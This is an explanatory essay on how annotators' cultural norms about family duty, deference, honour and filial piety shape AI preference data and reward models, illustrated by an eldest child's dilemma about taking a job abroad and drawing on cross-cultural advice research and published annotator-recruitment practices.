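# How annotators' cultural norms about family conflict shape AI preference data

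## From a family quarrel to a preference label

Preference data are records of people's choices between answers written by an AI model. AI companies use them to train chat assistants, mostly for qualities that no one can reduce to a rule, such as tact or good judgment. A company or research group pays or recruits people, called annotators, to compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. Each mark is called a preference label.

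When a question concerns a family conflict, the answer an annotator marks as better depends partly on what they believe about families. One annotator may believe that children owe their parents care and support (family obligation), that younger relatives should yield to elders (deference), or that relatives must protect the family's good name (honour). Another may put the individual's own choice first. Two such annotators can read the same pair of answers with equal care and prefer different ones.

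### The eldest child's question

An eldest child has a chance at a life-changing job in another country. Their parents are ageing and need regular support, which the younger siblings cannot provide alone. Relatives and the wider community say an eldest child has a duty to stay. The parents say they will manage, but the child can see they are struggling and asks an AI assistant what to do.

The dilemma is one of ten that Jeripity Venkata (2026) put to three commercial models in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit of AI advice. The models were asked to advise imagined users from ten countries, and their advice was more individualist on average than survey answers from those countries would predict. Jeripity Venkata suggests that annotators helped cause this difference, but the audit involved no annotators, so this remains a guess.

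An assistant could reasonably give any of these answers:

- Answer A: take the job, tell the family plainly what help you can give from abroad, and hold to those boundaries.
- Answer B: stay, and honour the duty that an eldest child has to ageing parents.
- Answer C: settle the terms of care with your parents and siblings first, including who will do what and who will pay, and only then decide about the job.

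None of the three contains a factual error, and a thoughtful friend might offer any of them. C takes a position too, although it looks neutral. It gives the family a say in a decision that A leaves to the child, and it treats leaving as a possibility, which B does not.

Few studies have measured both what annotators believe about families and how the same annotators label AI advice. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) comes close. It examines how people's demographic background and empathy relate to their preferences among AI responses on subjective matters such as moral reasoning and advice, and it reports marked divides between demographic groups. But background is a rough proxy for family norms, since two people of the same age, sex and country can disagree completely about what an eldest child owes the family.

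Other researchers have measured norms without collecting preference labels. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge whether someone should follow the local culture or a personal preference. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and had them answer culturally sensitive questions, many about family and kinship. Those participants wrote their own answers instead of comparing answers from a model.

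Asking annotators about their general values may not reveal how they would judge a particular family conflict. Yao and colleagues tested whether participants' questionnaire answers about abstract values predicted which of two values the same participants would rank higher in a concrete situation. The answers did so about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The situations covered many topics besides family, but the result is a reason to ask annotators about parents and children directly.

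### From prompt to trained assistant

Developers usually train on preference labels using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the three steps that OpenAI made standard with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. An annotator's norms can enter or be lost at several points in this process.

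The first is the prompt, the question the annotators see. Labels on family duty exist only if whoever chooses the questions includes family conflicts. The wording also matters. The eldest child's question mentions siblings who cannot cope and parents who are struggling, and A would be much easier to defend without those two sentences.

Next, the model itself usually writes the candidate answers. Lambert explains that developers want labels on answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because such labels train it better. But if the model tends to produce versions of A and C, an annotator who would have chosen B never gets to choose it. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer in a pair is only better than the alternative on the screen. An annotator who believes in B but sees A and C may settle for C, which the dataset then records as the preferred answer.

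Norms enter most directly through the annotator's choice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) use "positionality" to mean how people's social position and experience shape their understanding of the world, and argue that the make-up of the annotator group therefore affects the model. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure the effect. Annotators also work under written instructions, which may conflict with their own views. Lambert lists as open questions whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and whether labelling answers all day changes what they prefer.

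Much of what the annotator thought disappears at this point. Many interfaces offer a scale, for instance five points running from "first answer much better" through a tie to "second answer much better", but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred. An annotator who finds A shameful and one who finds it slightly less tactful than C then leave identical records. Meta's developers tried to keep some of this information for Llama 2 by training the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the preference was stronger. They dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

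A preference label usually omits the annotator's reasons too. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give the example of a parent who is offered a promotion. An adviser might recommend turning it down because being present for the children matters, or because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. In their experiment, 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chose among three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. The adviser chosen most often, with 40% of selections, argued from the participant's own priorities but recommended the opposite of what those priorities favoured. A preference label would have recorded only which adviser the participant chose.

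In the eldest child's case, an annotator might mark A as better because a salary earned abroad would pay for the parents' care. This annotator is reasoning from family obligation, but the data shows the same label it would if they had favored A for the child's independence.

It is also unclear how often people choose an answer because of the values it expresses. Yao and colleagues examined the comments in which users explained their preferences in PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models. They included only conversations about values or controversial subjects, which were not specifically about families. Only 11.4% of the comments gave agreement with the user's values as a reason, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. Users also did not cite values steadily more often as the two answers differed more in the values they expressed.

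This is good evidence that a preference label is a poor measure of values, but weaker evidence that values played no part, since people may call an answer helpful because it fits their idea of a good son or daughter.

### The formula and its single scale

The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each answer. Most developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another in a comparison:

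P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that an annotator marks A as better than B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers to this prompt, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A is one point ahead, and about 0.88 when A is two points ahead.

Training fits the reward model's scores to the annotators' labels. For each label, the developer's software computes the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. Suppose the annotator chose B while A was one point ahead. The formula gave that choice a probability of 0.27, so the error is about 1.31. If the annotator had chosen A, the error would have been about 0.31. The software then adjusts the reward model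 slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

The formula has one r_A and one r_B. It has no term for the person choosing, so it assumes that all annotators share a single scale of quality and that their choices differ only by chance. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) includes the step this formula omits. It starts with a separate utility for each annotator, a number for how good that person finds each answer. It then averages the annotators' choice probabilities and fits one score to the average. Combining many people's labels this way is called aggregation, and the resulting score no longer distinguishes one annotator from another.

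Whether this does any harm depends on why annotators differ. If they misread the answers or got tired, their errors tend to cancel, and the average approaches the quality they were all trying to judge. If they disagree about what an eldest child owes, there is no common quality for the average to approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the formula as a social-choice assumption once annotators differ, meaning one about how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. As a result, a view held by fewer annotators may have little effect on the scores.

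Even one annotator's preferences can violate the assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences can be circular when different features dominate different comparisons. Someone might prefer A to B because A is better for the career, B to C because B gives a definite answer, and C to A because C gives the parents a voice. The formula would then require r_A above r_B, r_B above r_C, and r_C above r_A, which is impossible.

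In the last step, the assistant writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Training still favours higher-scoring answers, so a modest preference for A over B among annotators can become a much more consistent preference in the assistant's advice. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the labels, which is called direct preference optimisation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, this does not solve the aggregation problem, because the method still relies on an implicit score and does not address whose preferences count.

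Human annotators are no longer the only source of labels. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and that of a language model's label at less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced for its Claude models, a language model uses a written principle to compare two answers. Norms about families can enter through the principles or through what the judging model has already learned. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest assistants, which limits how much of any assistant's family advice they can trace to annotators.

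Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. In family advice, some of that noise may be honest disagreement about what relatives owe each other. Lambert leaves open whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal.

### Tasks with and without a right answer

The problem hardly arises in some kinds of training. A developer who wants preference data for mathematics can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and let a program label them. If two annotators disagree about a sum, at least one has made a mistake, and a more careful check will show which. Lambert gives a similar example with a prompt that asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Anyone can check the first letters, though the poem's quality is a matter of taste.

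Giving advice rarely means finding a single correct answer and usually means trading one value against another, as Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Growth First, Care Second?*. Recruiting a thousand more annotators for the eldest child's question would give a more precise estimate of how that group divides between A and B, but it would not show that the smaller side had made an error. A thousand annotators from another country or generation might divide the other way.

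Such an answer contains checkable claims as well as contested judgments. The assistant may be wrong about whether the parents could get a visa or what home care costs, and annotators have reason to mark it down for that, whatever their cultural norms. A single label mixes these factual errors with the contested judgments. An annotator may prefer C to B because C respects the child's choice, or because B makes a false claim about pensions.

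Developers have begun to judge more answers of this kind with rubrics. A rubric lists requirements for the answer to a particular prompt, and a language model checks each answer against the list. Lambert reports gains from this in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. A rubric for the eldest child's question could require the answer to mention the parents' need for care, and a model could check that fairly reliably. It could also require the answer to affirm the child's right to choose, which would be just as easy to check and would count against B from the start. Whoever writes the rubric makes the judgment that the annotator would otherwise have made.

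## How cultures differ on good advice in family conflicts

Cultures differ in how much weight they give each demand on the eldest child deciding whether to take a job abroad. They also differ in how they expect an adviser to handle a quarrel, for instance whether to take a side, look for a compromise or speak bluntly. An annotator may apply both sets of norms when comparing two answers.

Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who studied how people give or judge advice, with no AI involved. Only some of it concerns families.

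### Three norms that can conflict

Deference, honour and family obligation often recommend the same thing, which makes them easy to confuse. Three made-up cases pull them apart.

Deference is the norm that elders or heads of the family decide and younger or lower-ranking members should yield to them. Suppose a woman runs the shop her father built and wants to stop selling newspapers. Her father, who has retired, says no. Nobody's welfare depends on the newspapers and the neighbours don't care. An annotator who believes in deference will still prefer an answer that tells her to accept her father's decision, while one who doesn't will think the decision is hers because she runs the shop.

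Honour is the worth a person or family has through their reputation, which relatives have a duty to protect. Suppose the police have arrested a man for drink-driving, and a neighbour asks his sister why he hasn't been around. No elder has told her what to say, and her brother needs nothing from her, so she only has to decide whether she owes it to her family to keep quiet about the arrest.

Family obligation is the duty to support, obey or care for relatives. Obedience overlaps with deference, but support and care are distinct from it. For example, a father who needs someone to drive him to dialysis three times a week might tell his daughter not to trouble herself. To meet her obligation, she would have to drive him anyway instead of deferring to him and staying at home.

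The eldest child's question has the same structure as the dialysis case. The parents say they will manage, so a strictly deferential child could take them at their word and leave. Answer B says to stay, out of obligation to the parents and, to the extent that relatives and neighbours would think less of the family if the child left, to protect the family's honour. So an annotator who rejects deference entirely could still choose B.

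*The impact of college students' dual filial piety on filial practice* (2026) quotes a similar distinction from the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic from ancient China. The passage ranks three grades of filial piety, with respect for one's parents first, keeping them from disgrace second, and providing for them third. These correspond roughly to deference, honour and obligation, although a person can respect a parent without yielding to them. An annotator thinking about the dialysis case might well rank material support first instead.

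### Dignity, face and honour

The standard psychological account of honour, set out by Leung and Cohen (2011) in *Within- and between-culture variation*, distinguishes cultures of dignity, face and honour by what gives a person worth. In a dignity culture, everyone has worth from birth and other people's opinions can't remove it. In a face culture, worth depends on how others see a person's conduct within a social hierarchy, so people protect one another's standing by avoiding open conflict. In an honour culture, people must claim worth for themselves and have others grant it, so an insult calls for a reply.

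The sister with the curious neighbour would get different advice under dignity, face and honour norms. Someone following dignity norms might tell her that her brother's arrest doesn't reflect on her and that she can be as open as she likes. Someone following face norms might help her change the subject without embarrassing anyone. If the neighbour asked with contempt, someone following honour norms might tell her to defend her brother. Relatives also sometimes invoke honour to justify coercion, so developers face the question of which judgments to count.

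Leung and Cohen explain behaviour by culture, person and situation together, an approach they call CuPS. A person can accept or reject the ideals of the surrounding culture, and only some situations bring those ideals to mind. For preference data, this suggests that an annotator's norms could matter a great deal on one prompt and hardly at all on the next. A question about an insult at a wedding might raise concerns about honour that a question about care-home fees would not.

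Later surveys broadly support this map. People in the Middle East and North Africa tend to see honour values as the most widely held in their societies, while people in East Asia tend to name face values and people in English-speaking Western countries dignity values. These perceptions of what others value explained several of the psychological differences between Mediterranean and other societies better than people's own values did. A questionnaire about annotators' personal values alone could therefore miss part of what guides them, such as their sense of what the neighbours would say.

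### Filial piety as affection and as obedience

Research on filial piety most directly addresses what children owe their parents, a question that the concepts of dignity, face and honour leave open. The standard account divides filial piety into two parts. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) traces these parts to the Confucian principles of favouring those to whom one is closest and respecting those who are older or higher in rank.

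Reciprocal filial piety follows from the first principle. It grows out of affection developed over years with one's parents, and it includes emotional care as well as physical and financial help as they age. Authoritarian filial piety follows from the second. Children set aside their own wishes and follow their parents' because parents are senior, and they continue the family line and protect the family's reputation.

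Psychologists measure reciprocal and authoritarian filial piety with the Dual Filial Piety Scale. People rate 16 items, eight for each type, from "extremely unimportant" to "extremely important". *Mental Health of Chinese People During the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives sample items. One reciprocal item is talking often with one's parents to understand their thoughts and feelings. Two authoritarian items are taking parents' suggestions even when one disagrees and letting them handle one's income before marriage. In that study, people answered the items within each type consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for the reciprocal items and 0.86 for the authoritarian ones.

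The scale's two parts only partly match the three norms. Authoritarian filial piety combines deference with concern for reputation, and both parts include support for parents, but from different motives. Someone who scored high on the authoritarian part might be worried about obedience, gossip, or both. To learn how an annotator would judge the shop case or the neighbour case, a researcher would have to look at individual items or ask about such cases directly.

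A person can be high in both reciprocal and authoritarian filial piety, in only one, or in neither, and Bedford and Yeh describe all four combinations. People high in both look for ways to combine their parents' needs with their own. Those high only in the reciprocal kind put personal choice before role obligations and experience care for parents as love. Those high only in the authoritarian kind focus on obligations and tend to experience them as self-sacrifice. People low in both keep their distance from their parents. Bedford and Yeh did not ask any of these groups to judge advice. Going by their description, though, someone high in both would probably like Answer C, which settles the parents' care before the child decides about the job, and someone high only in the authoritarian kind would probably prefer Answer B.

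The motive also seems to matter to the people involved. Bedford and Yeh cite research on adult children caring for parents at the end of life. Care that stemmed from the reciprocal dimension was associated with less stress for the children and a greater sense of worth for the parents, while care that stemmed from the authoritarian dimension showed neither benefit. These are correlations, and a good relationship may produce both the affection and the easier caregiving. Still, they give an annotator a reason to consider how an answer explains the duty, even when two answers recommend the same act.

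The psychologists Miller, Das and Chakravarthy found that people in India tend to experience a duty to help as something they choose. Advice to "do what you want, not what your family expects" may therefore assume a conflict that an Indian user doesn't feel. An annotator with the same experience could mark that advice down even if they think the user's wishes matter.

Western traditions differ less from Asian ones on this point than the contrast between duty and freedom suggests. Bedford and Yeh discuss a philosopher who held that grown children owe their parents "nothing", but that love and friendship are the right grounds for helping them. Helping on those grounds is close to reciprocal filial piety. *Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States*, which compares Asian and Caucasian Americans, also notes that people in both Asian and Western societies care for ageing parents.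 Two annotators may therefore both want the eldest child to help but disagree about whether the child may set limits on that help.

Psychologists once tested moral development in Chinese societies with dilemmas and a scoring system devised by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. According to Bedford and Yeh, the system could not score many of the participants' answers, and most of the unscorable answers involved filial piety. Kohlberg had defined the highest stages of moral maturity by Western liberal and individualist ideals. A rubric for grading AI advice could repeat the mistake if its author treated independence from one's parents as a sign of maturity.

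### Taking sides or finding a middle way

Two annotators could hold the same beliefs about parents and children and still disagree about whether an adviser should declare one party right.

Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, tested this with a family conflict. Three mothers had each raised a daughter by a set of values, and the daughters, now grown, were rejecting many of those values. At the University of Michigan, 32 Chinese and 34 white American graduate students in the natural sciences wrote down how they thought the conflict had arisen and how it might be resolved.

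Coders then classified a response as dialectical if it considered both sides and tried to reconcile them through compromise, as when a student wrote that mothers and daughters had failed to understand each other. The other responses generally found fault with only one side, for example by saying that mothers had to recognise their daughters' right to their own values.

The coders classed 72% of the Chinese responses (about 23 of 32 students) and 26% of the American ones (about 9 of 34) as dialectical. The odds of a compromise were therefore roughly seven times as high among the Chinese students. If nationality made no difference, a chi-square value as large as the one observed, 13.61, would occur less than once in a thousand times.

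The students also read about a conflict between having fun and going to school. Only 12% of the American responses were dialectical this time, compared with about half of the Chinese responses. Chinese students favored compromise less often in this conflict than in the one between mothers and daughters.

The family result doesn't show that Chinese students sided with parents. Responses that blamed only the daughters and responses that blamed only the mothers both counted as non-dialectical, so the percentages don't reveal how many students in either group supported parental authority. Most of the Chinese students divided the blame between mothers and daughters, which is different from telling the daughters to obey. Their responses look more like Answer C to the eldest child's question than like Answer B.

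Peng and Nisbett suspected that their figures understated the difference, because the Chinese students had lived in the United States for several years. That is plausible, but 66 science students from one university's family housing are a narrow sample for claims about two countries. The students also wrote their own responses, and people might accept one-sided advice that they would not have written themselves.

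Another of Peng and Nisbett's experiments is closer to preference labeling. The same students read pairs of arguments for the same conclusion. One argument in each pair argued that the opposing view contradicted itself or was impossible, and the other appealed to context and the whole picture. The students said which they found more persuasive and which they liked more. The topics were falling objects and the existence of God. On an index from 0 to 4, where 4 meant choosing the contextual argument every time, the Chinese students averaged 2.22 and the Americans 1.56.

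This is a moderate difference, a little over half a standard deviation, and both groups chose some of each kind. Because the two arguments reached the same conclusion, people could not have preferred one for its conclusion. That control matters for labelling, because pairs of AI answers about families rarely have it.

Another experiment suggests that seeing two answers together may affect annotators from different cultures differently. Peng and Nisbett gave 102 undergraduates at Michigan and 136 at Beijing University short reports of research findings. One topic was whether strong or weak family ties are better for a person's social ability. Some students read one finding on each topic, and others read two that seemed to conflict. American students who read both believed the more plausible finding more strongly than those who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the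 more plausible finding less, and the less plausible one more, than those who had read only one.

The students judged factual claims, so extending the result to advice is speculative. If it did extend, seeing answers A and B together would make an American annotator surer of whichever they already favoured, while a Chinese annotator would see more merit in each. On a five-point scale, the American would tend to mark "much better" and the Chinese annotator "slightly better". This possibility suggests caution when comparing the strength of preferences between countries.

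Later research supports the general pattern. In 2026 UC Santa Barbara announced a meta-analysis, led by the psychologist Julie Spencer-Rodgers, of 139 studies in 28 countries. All the studies used the Dialectical Self Scale, a questionnaire about how comfortable people are with contradiction and change in themselves. South Korea, Japan and China were among the highest scorers, and many Western English-speaking countries scored near the middle. This evidence is much broader than a sample of 66 students, but it concerns how people see themselves. Someone can accept mixed feelings about their own partner and still want an adviser to say plainly that a mother is wrong.

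### Choosing advice about a cousin's marriage

In 2026 *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* published a study of advice among Americans, Chinese and Indians. In its second experiment, which closely resembles a labelling task, 623 people chose among three styles of advice about a cousin's cheating spouse. The researchers meant all three answers to recommend disclosure, so that participants would choose between ways of giving the same advice.

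The choices differed strongly by country, with a chi-square of 261.28. For a table of three countries and three styles, a value above about 18 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. With 623 people, 261.28 corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.46, on a scale from 0 (country and choice are unrelated) to 1 (country determines the choice). Knowing someone's country would therefore help a good deal in predicting their choice, although many people chose differently from their compatriots.

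This experiment probably comes closest to direct evidence that annotators from different cultures would label the same family advice differently. Three features of the experiment make it harder to tell why they would.

The three sample answers differed in substance as well as tone, so a participant could have chosen one for what it proposed. Suppose one answer told the adviser to speak to the cousin at once, and another said to think first about what the news would do to the marriage. Both end in disclosure, but they give different advice. A developer who reads a preference label as a judgment about tone would have the same difficulty, because the annotator may have chosen the answer for its advice.

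Recruitment also varied by country. The researchers recruited the Americans and the Chinese through online research platforms, Prolific and Credamo respectively, and the Indians through a university in Mysore. Differences in age, education and experience with surveys could therefore have contributed to the gap. Recruitment is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, but the gap's exact size is weak evidence of how much the three national populations differ.

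The measure of dialectical thinking was unreliable in India. Its Cronbach's alpha was −0.429, whereas a usable scale normally has an alpha of about 0.7 or more. A negative alpha means that answers to different items tended to be negatively correlated, which often happens when people agree with both a statement and its reverse. Researchers therefore can't use the scores to tell how dialectical the Indian participants were, or whether dialectical thinking explains which advice they chose.

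An earlier conference poster points to a similar division between the three countries. In *Advice to Advice Givers Revised*, Wang (2019) gave Chinese, American and Indian participants short scenarios and asked what advice they would give. Chinese and Americans both tended to advise indirectly, though through different strategies, while Indians tended to state their true opinions. The abstract reports no sample sizes or percentages, so the poster is much weaker evidence than the 2026 experiment. One advantage is that participants answered in their own words instead of choosing from three prepared answers.

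### Why "collectivist" is too coarse

Researchers often classify countries as individualist or collectivist. Under this classification, China and India are both collectivist, so a developer worried about American bias might recruit annotators from either country to represent the collectivist view.

The 2026 advice study is strong evidence against grouping Chinese and Indian participants together. The two groups scored similarly on allocentrism, the tendency to see oneself as bound up with close others, but preferred different advice, so how closely they felt tied to other people does not explain the difference. Wang's poster also provides evidence against the grouping, since its Chinese participants were closer to the Americans than to the Indians on directness.

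Dialectical thinking does not follow the division either. *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found it to be distinct from collectivism. Latin American countries such as Venezuela, Guatemala and Colombia tended to score lower than the English-speaking West. Yet Hispanic culture is known for strong family loyalty, and Bedford and Yeh note that Hispanic familism, which places family ties above individual desires, overlaps with authoritarian filial piety. A Colombian and a Korean annotator might therefore agree that the eldest child owes the parents a great deal, but disagree about whether the adviser should say so outright or look for a middle way.

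Cultures that stress close relationships may still differ in how much they value advice. The psychologist Yulia Chentsova Dutton and the communication researcher Erina MacGeorge proposed a project, described on the grant database Grantome, to compare European Americans, Chinese, Russians and African Americans. They expected advice to have more drawbacks where people prize independence, as in North America, and where they prize face and harmony, as in East Asia. They expected people to welcome advice more in Russian and African American settings, which place more emphasis on solving practical problems together. Although these were hypotheses for the project to test, they show that specialists in advice did not expect all collectivist cultures to respond to it in the same way.

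A better approach is to measure the relevant beliefs in each person. *A Mediation Model of Giving Advice Intention across Two Cultures* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) did this with 173 American and 269 Chinese students. It measured their individualism and collectivism, their attitudes to giving advice and what they thought others expected of them. Researchers could do the same with annotators by asking a few questions about who should decide in a family, what children owe their parents and how much reputation matters. These questions would also help because people within a single country differ, including in how they judge AI answers.

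### What people want from advice in general

Some preferences seem to hold across cultures. For *When Should Advice Be Given?*, 572 people in the United States and 540 in mainland China read about receiving advice from a friend. In some versions, the friend first offered emotional support, then asked about the problem and analysed it, and only then gave advice. Both groups judged the advice better in that order and said they were more likely to follow it.

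A related dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, concluded more broadly that Americans and Chinese process advice in very similar ways. It drew on three studies, one of which had 220 Chinese and 431 American students. This tempers Peng and Nisbett's findings. The problems were not specifically family conflicts, and people agree more easily on sympathy and the order of a reply than on what a daughter owes her mother. But if two AI answers differ mainly in whether they listen before they advise, American and Chinese annotators will probably choose the same one.

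That agreement could also hide disagreement about family norms. Suppose Answer A advises leaving and opens with two sentences of sympathy, while Answer B starts with a verdict. An annotator who believes the eldest child should stay might still mark A as better because B is cold. Developers would then have a label in favour of leaving from someone who thinks leaving is wrong. To find out what annotators believe about the duty, a researcher would have to write both answers with equal warmth.

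However, people don't value comfort equally everywhere. *How Culture Shapes the Way We Care for Other People's Emotions* (Steigman, 2026) describes a study in 17 countries which found that people in more individualist cultures were more motivated to make others feel better, and more likely to act on this, for example by expressing care. This contradicts the common picture of individualists as cooler towards others. Annotators in some countries may therefore choose responses that open with reassurance more often than annotators in others do, whatever advice follows.

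How people react to advice also depends on whether they asked for it. Tavakoli (2013) reports an earlier comparison in which Canadians asked for less advice than Iranians did and felt more pressured by advice they had not asked for. AI assistants often give advice beyond what the user asked for. For example, a user who wants help wording a message to their father may also get a paragraph on setting boundaries with him. If the comparison holds for AI, a Canadian annotator would be more likely than an Iranian one to find that paragraph intrusive, even while agreeing with its advice.

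Much of what psychologists know about how people take advice may not apply across cultures. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025), a study in 12 countries, notes that the evidence that people discount others' advice comes mostly from laboratories in rich, industrialised Western societies. Iran and India appear far less often in this research than the United States and China, and studies of family conflict are even rarer.

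### How filial norms have changed

Even a good measurement of a culture's family norms can go out of date. Bedford and Yeh describe how filial piety in China has changed. Before 221 BCE, it emphasized affection and mutual care between parent and child. From the Han dynasty to the fall of the Qing in 1911, it emphasized obedience, which suited emperors who wanted their subjects to see parental authority as a model for imperial authority.

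Who owes the care has changed too. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most elderly people in Chinese communities lived with a married child, usually a son. A daughter supported her own parents until she married, and after that her first duty was to her husband's parents. Communist legislation later made sons and daughters equally responsible for their birth parents. The eldest child doesn't say in the question whether they are a son or a married daughter, which an annotator with the older norm in mind would need to know before choosing between A and B.

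Psychologists disagreed for years about whether filial piety was declining. Bedford and Yeh argue that the two sides were measuring different things. Researchers who asked about obedience and deference reported a decline, while those who asked about care and support in the same period found no change. More recent studies using the dual model also find that people endorse the authoritarian part of filial piety less than before. Similarly, research on Chinese immigrant families in New Zealand found that authoritarian beliefs were open to change in the new setting, while relational beliefs stayed stable.

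The explanation fits the findings well, but Yeh and Bedford developed the dual model themselves, and part of the stability may come from how they define reciprocal filial piety. They describe it as the universal core of the relationship between parent and child, so they would expect it to last. The items that measure it are also easy to agree with, since few people anywhere would say that understanding their parents is unimportant. Scores could therefore stay high even if people's views on money, housing or daily care changed a great deal.

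Deference persists among young people in China. Bedford and Yeh cite a two-year study in which Chinese adolescents scored higher on reciprocal than on authoritarian filial piety, but their authoritarian beliefs still helped explain how they dealt with their parents, especially when it came to obedience. Researchers are still studying differences within China. *Adolescents' Filial Piety Attitudes in Relation to Their Perceived Parenting Styles* (2022) followed urban and rural adolescents over time, and the 2026 study of college students examined how their filial beliefs relate to what they do for their parents.

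China has turned some of these duties into law. Its 1980 Marriage Law gave parents who cannot support themselves the right to demand payments from their children. From the mid-1980s, families could also sign a Family Support Agreement, a voluntary contract that the authorities can enforce in court. Some local governments also required adult children to pay their parents a monthly allowance and take them for a monthly haircut. According to research that Bedford and Yeh cite, the agreements made care less spontaneous and affectionate and led to more family lawsuits.

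An annotator in China may therefore mark down Answer A on legal as well as moral grounds, because it advises deciding what help to give and holding to those boundaries.

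## Who the annotators are and what they are shown

Before anyone compares two answers to the eldest child's question, a developer chooses the annotators, tells them how to judge, and selects the answers they will see. Any of these choices can prevent someone who believes the child should stay from saying so, and the finished dataset won't show that this happened.

### Recruiting and screening

OpenAI's researchers chose the annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often candidates agreed with the researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts.

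A test like this can reject people for their norms as well as for carelessness. Suppose it had 20 comparisons, six of them about family conflicts, and the researchers preferred the more independent answer in all six. A careful candidate who believed in family obligation might match the researchers on the other 14 but differ on the six about families, score 70%, and probably be rejected. A candidate who shared the researchers' view of families but made four careless mistakes elsewhere would score 80% and pass. OpenAI's test covered sensitive speech and the ranking of answers, not family conflicts specifically, so this example shows only what such a rule could do.

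For a dataset they described in 2022, Anthropic's researchers mainly chose annotators who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations with the model, instead of filtering them by agreement. They banned only a few, whose work was very poor. This left more room for unusual views about families, but 28 of the 115 annotators gave most of the labels, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The dataset has 169,352 comparisons, so those 28 people averaged more than 3,000 each.

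Only one annotator judged each prompt, and the published data does not link labels to annotators. If one of the 28 had firm views about what children owe their parents, those views could have shaped every family question that person labelled, and no outsider could trace the influence. These examples are old, and both companies' current annotators may be different.

The public PRISM dataset of conversations includes much more information about its participants. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many registered workers would not dominate the sample. Each participant completed a survey and then talked to several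 models, and an anonymous code links each score to that person's profile.

The group was still more White, Western and educated than the world's population, and people who spoke no English could not take part.

PRISM participants also wrote their own questions. The researchers asked them to raise something that represented their values in two of their six conversations, and the suggested topics included family and relationships. This is a good way to collect problems that people care about, but it makes disagreement hard to study. If one participant asks about a mother-in-law and another about a brother's debts, we can't tell from their scores whether they would disagree about either problem.

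In 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta disclosed a good deal about how they recruited annotators for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company, which paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. The annotators worked in two rounds in 2025. The researchers wanted them to resemble each country's users of generative AI, and published details of how far they fell short.

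Age was one of the main problems. People over 55 had so much trouble with the labelling software that they needed help by video call. In India, 74% of annotators were between 18 and 34 and only 4% (about 50 of 1,192) were 55 or older, while in the United States 12% were 55 or older. This may not matter much for most prompts, but the eldest child's question sets a grown child's plans against the needs of ageing parents, and few of these annotators were old enough to be in the parents' position.

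The annotators were also highly educated. In each country, roughly three quarters or more had completed a post-secondary qualification, partly because annotators had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English, even though they could judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese. The second round of hiring targeted groups that the first had missed. The researchers then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not also balance it by education.

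Meta's team removed more than 350 annotators, but on different grounds from OpenAI's. Some of its checks offered one relevant answer among several absurd ones, such as a school essay alongside a recipe and a cruise booking. Nobody fails that test because of their views on filial piety, but the team also audited annotators' written reasons, which is less neutral. An auditor might mark "because she is his mother" as a poor explanation, although some annotators would consider it complete.

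### A personal opinion or a guideline

The instructions for Community Alignment asked annotators for their personal opinions and told them, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Kirk and colleagues likewise gave PRISM participants no definition of a good answer. Instructions like these let annotators apply their own family norms.

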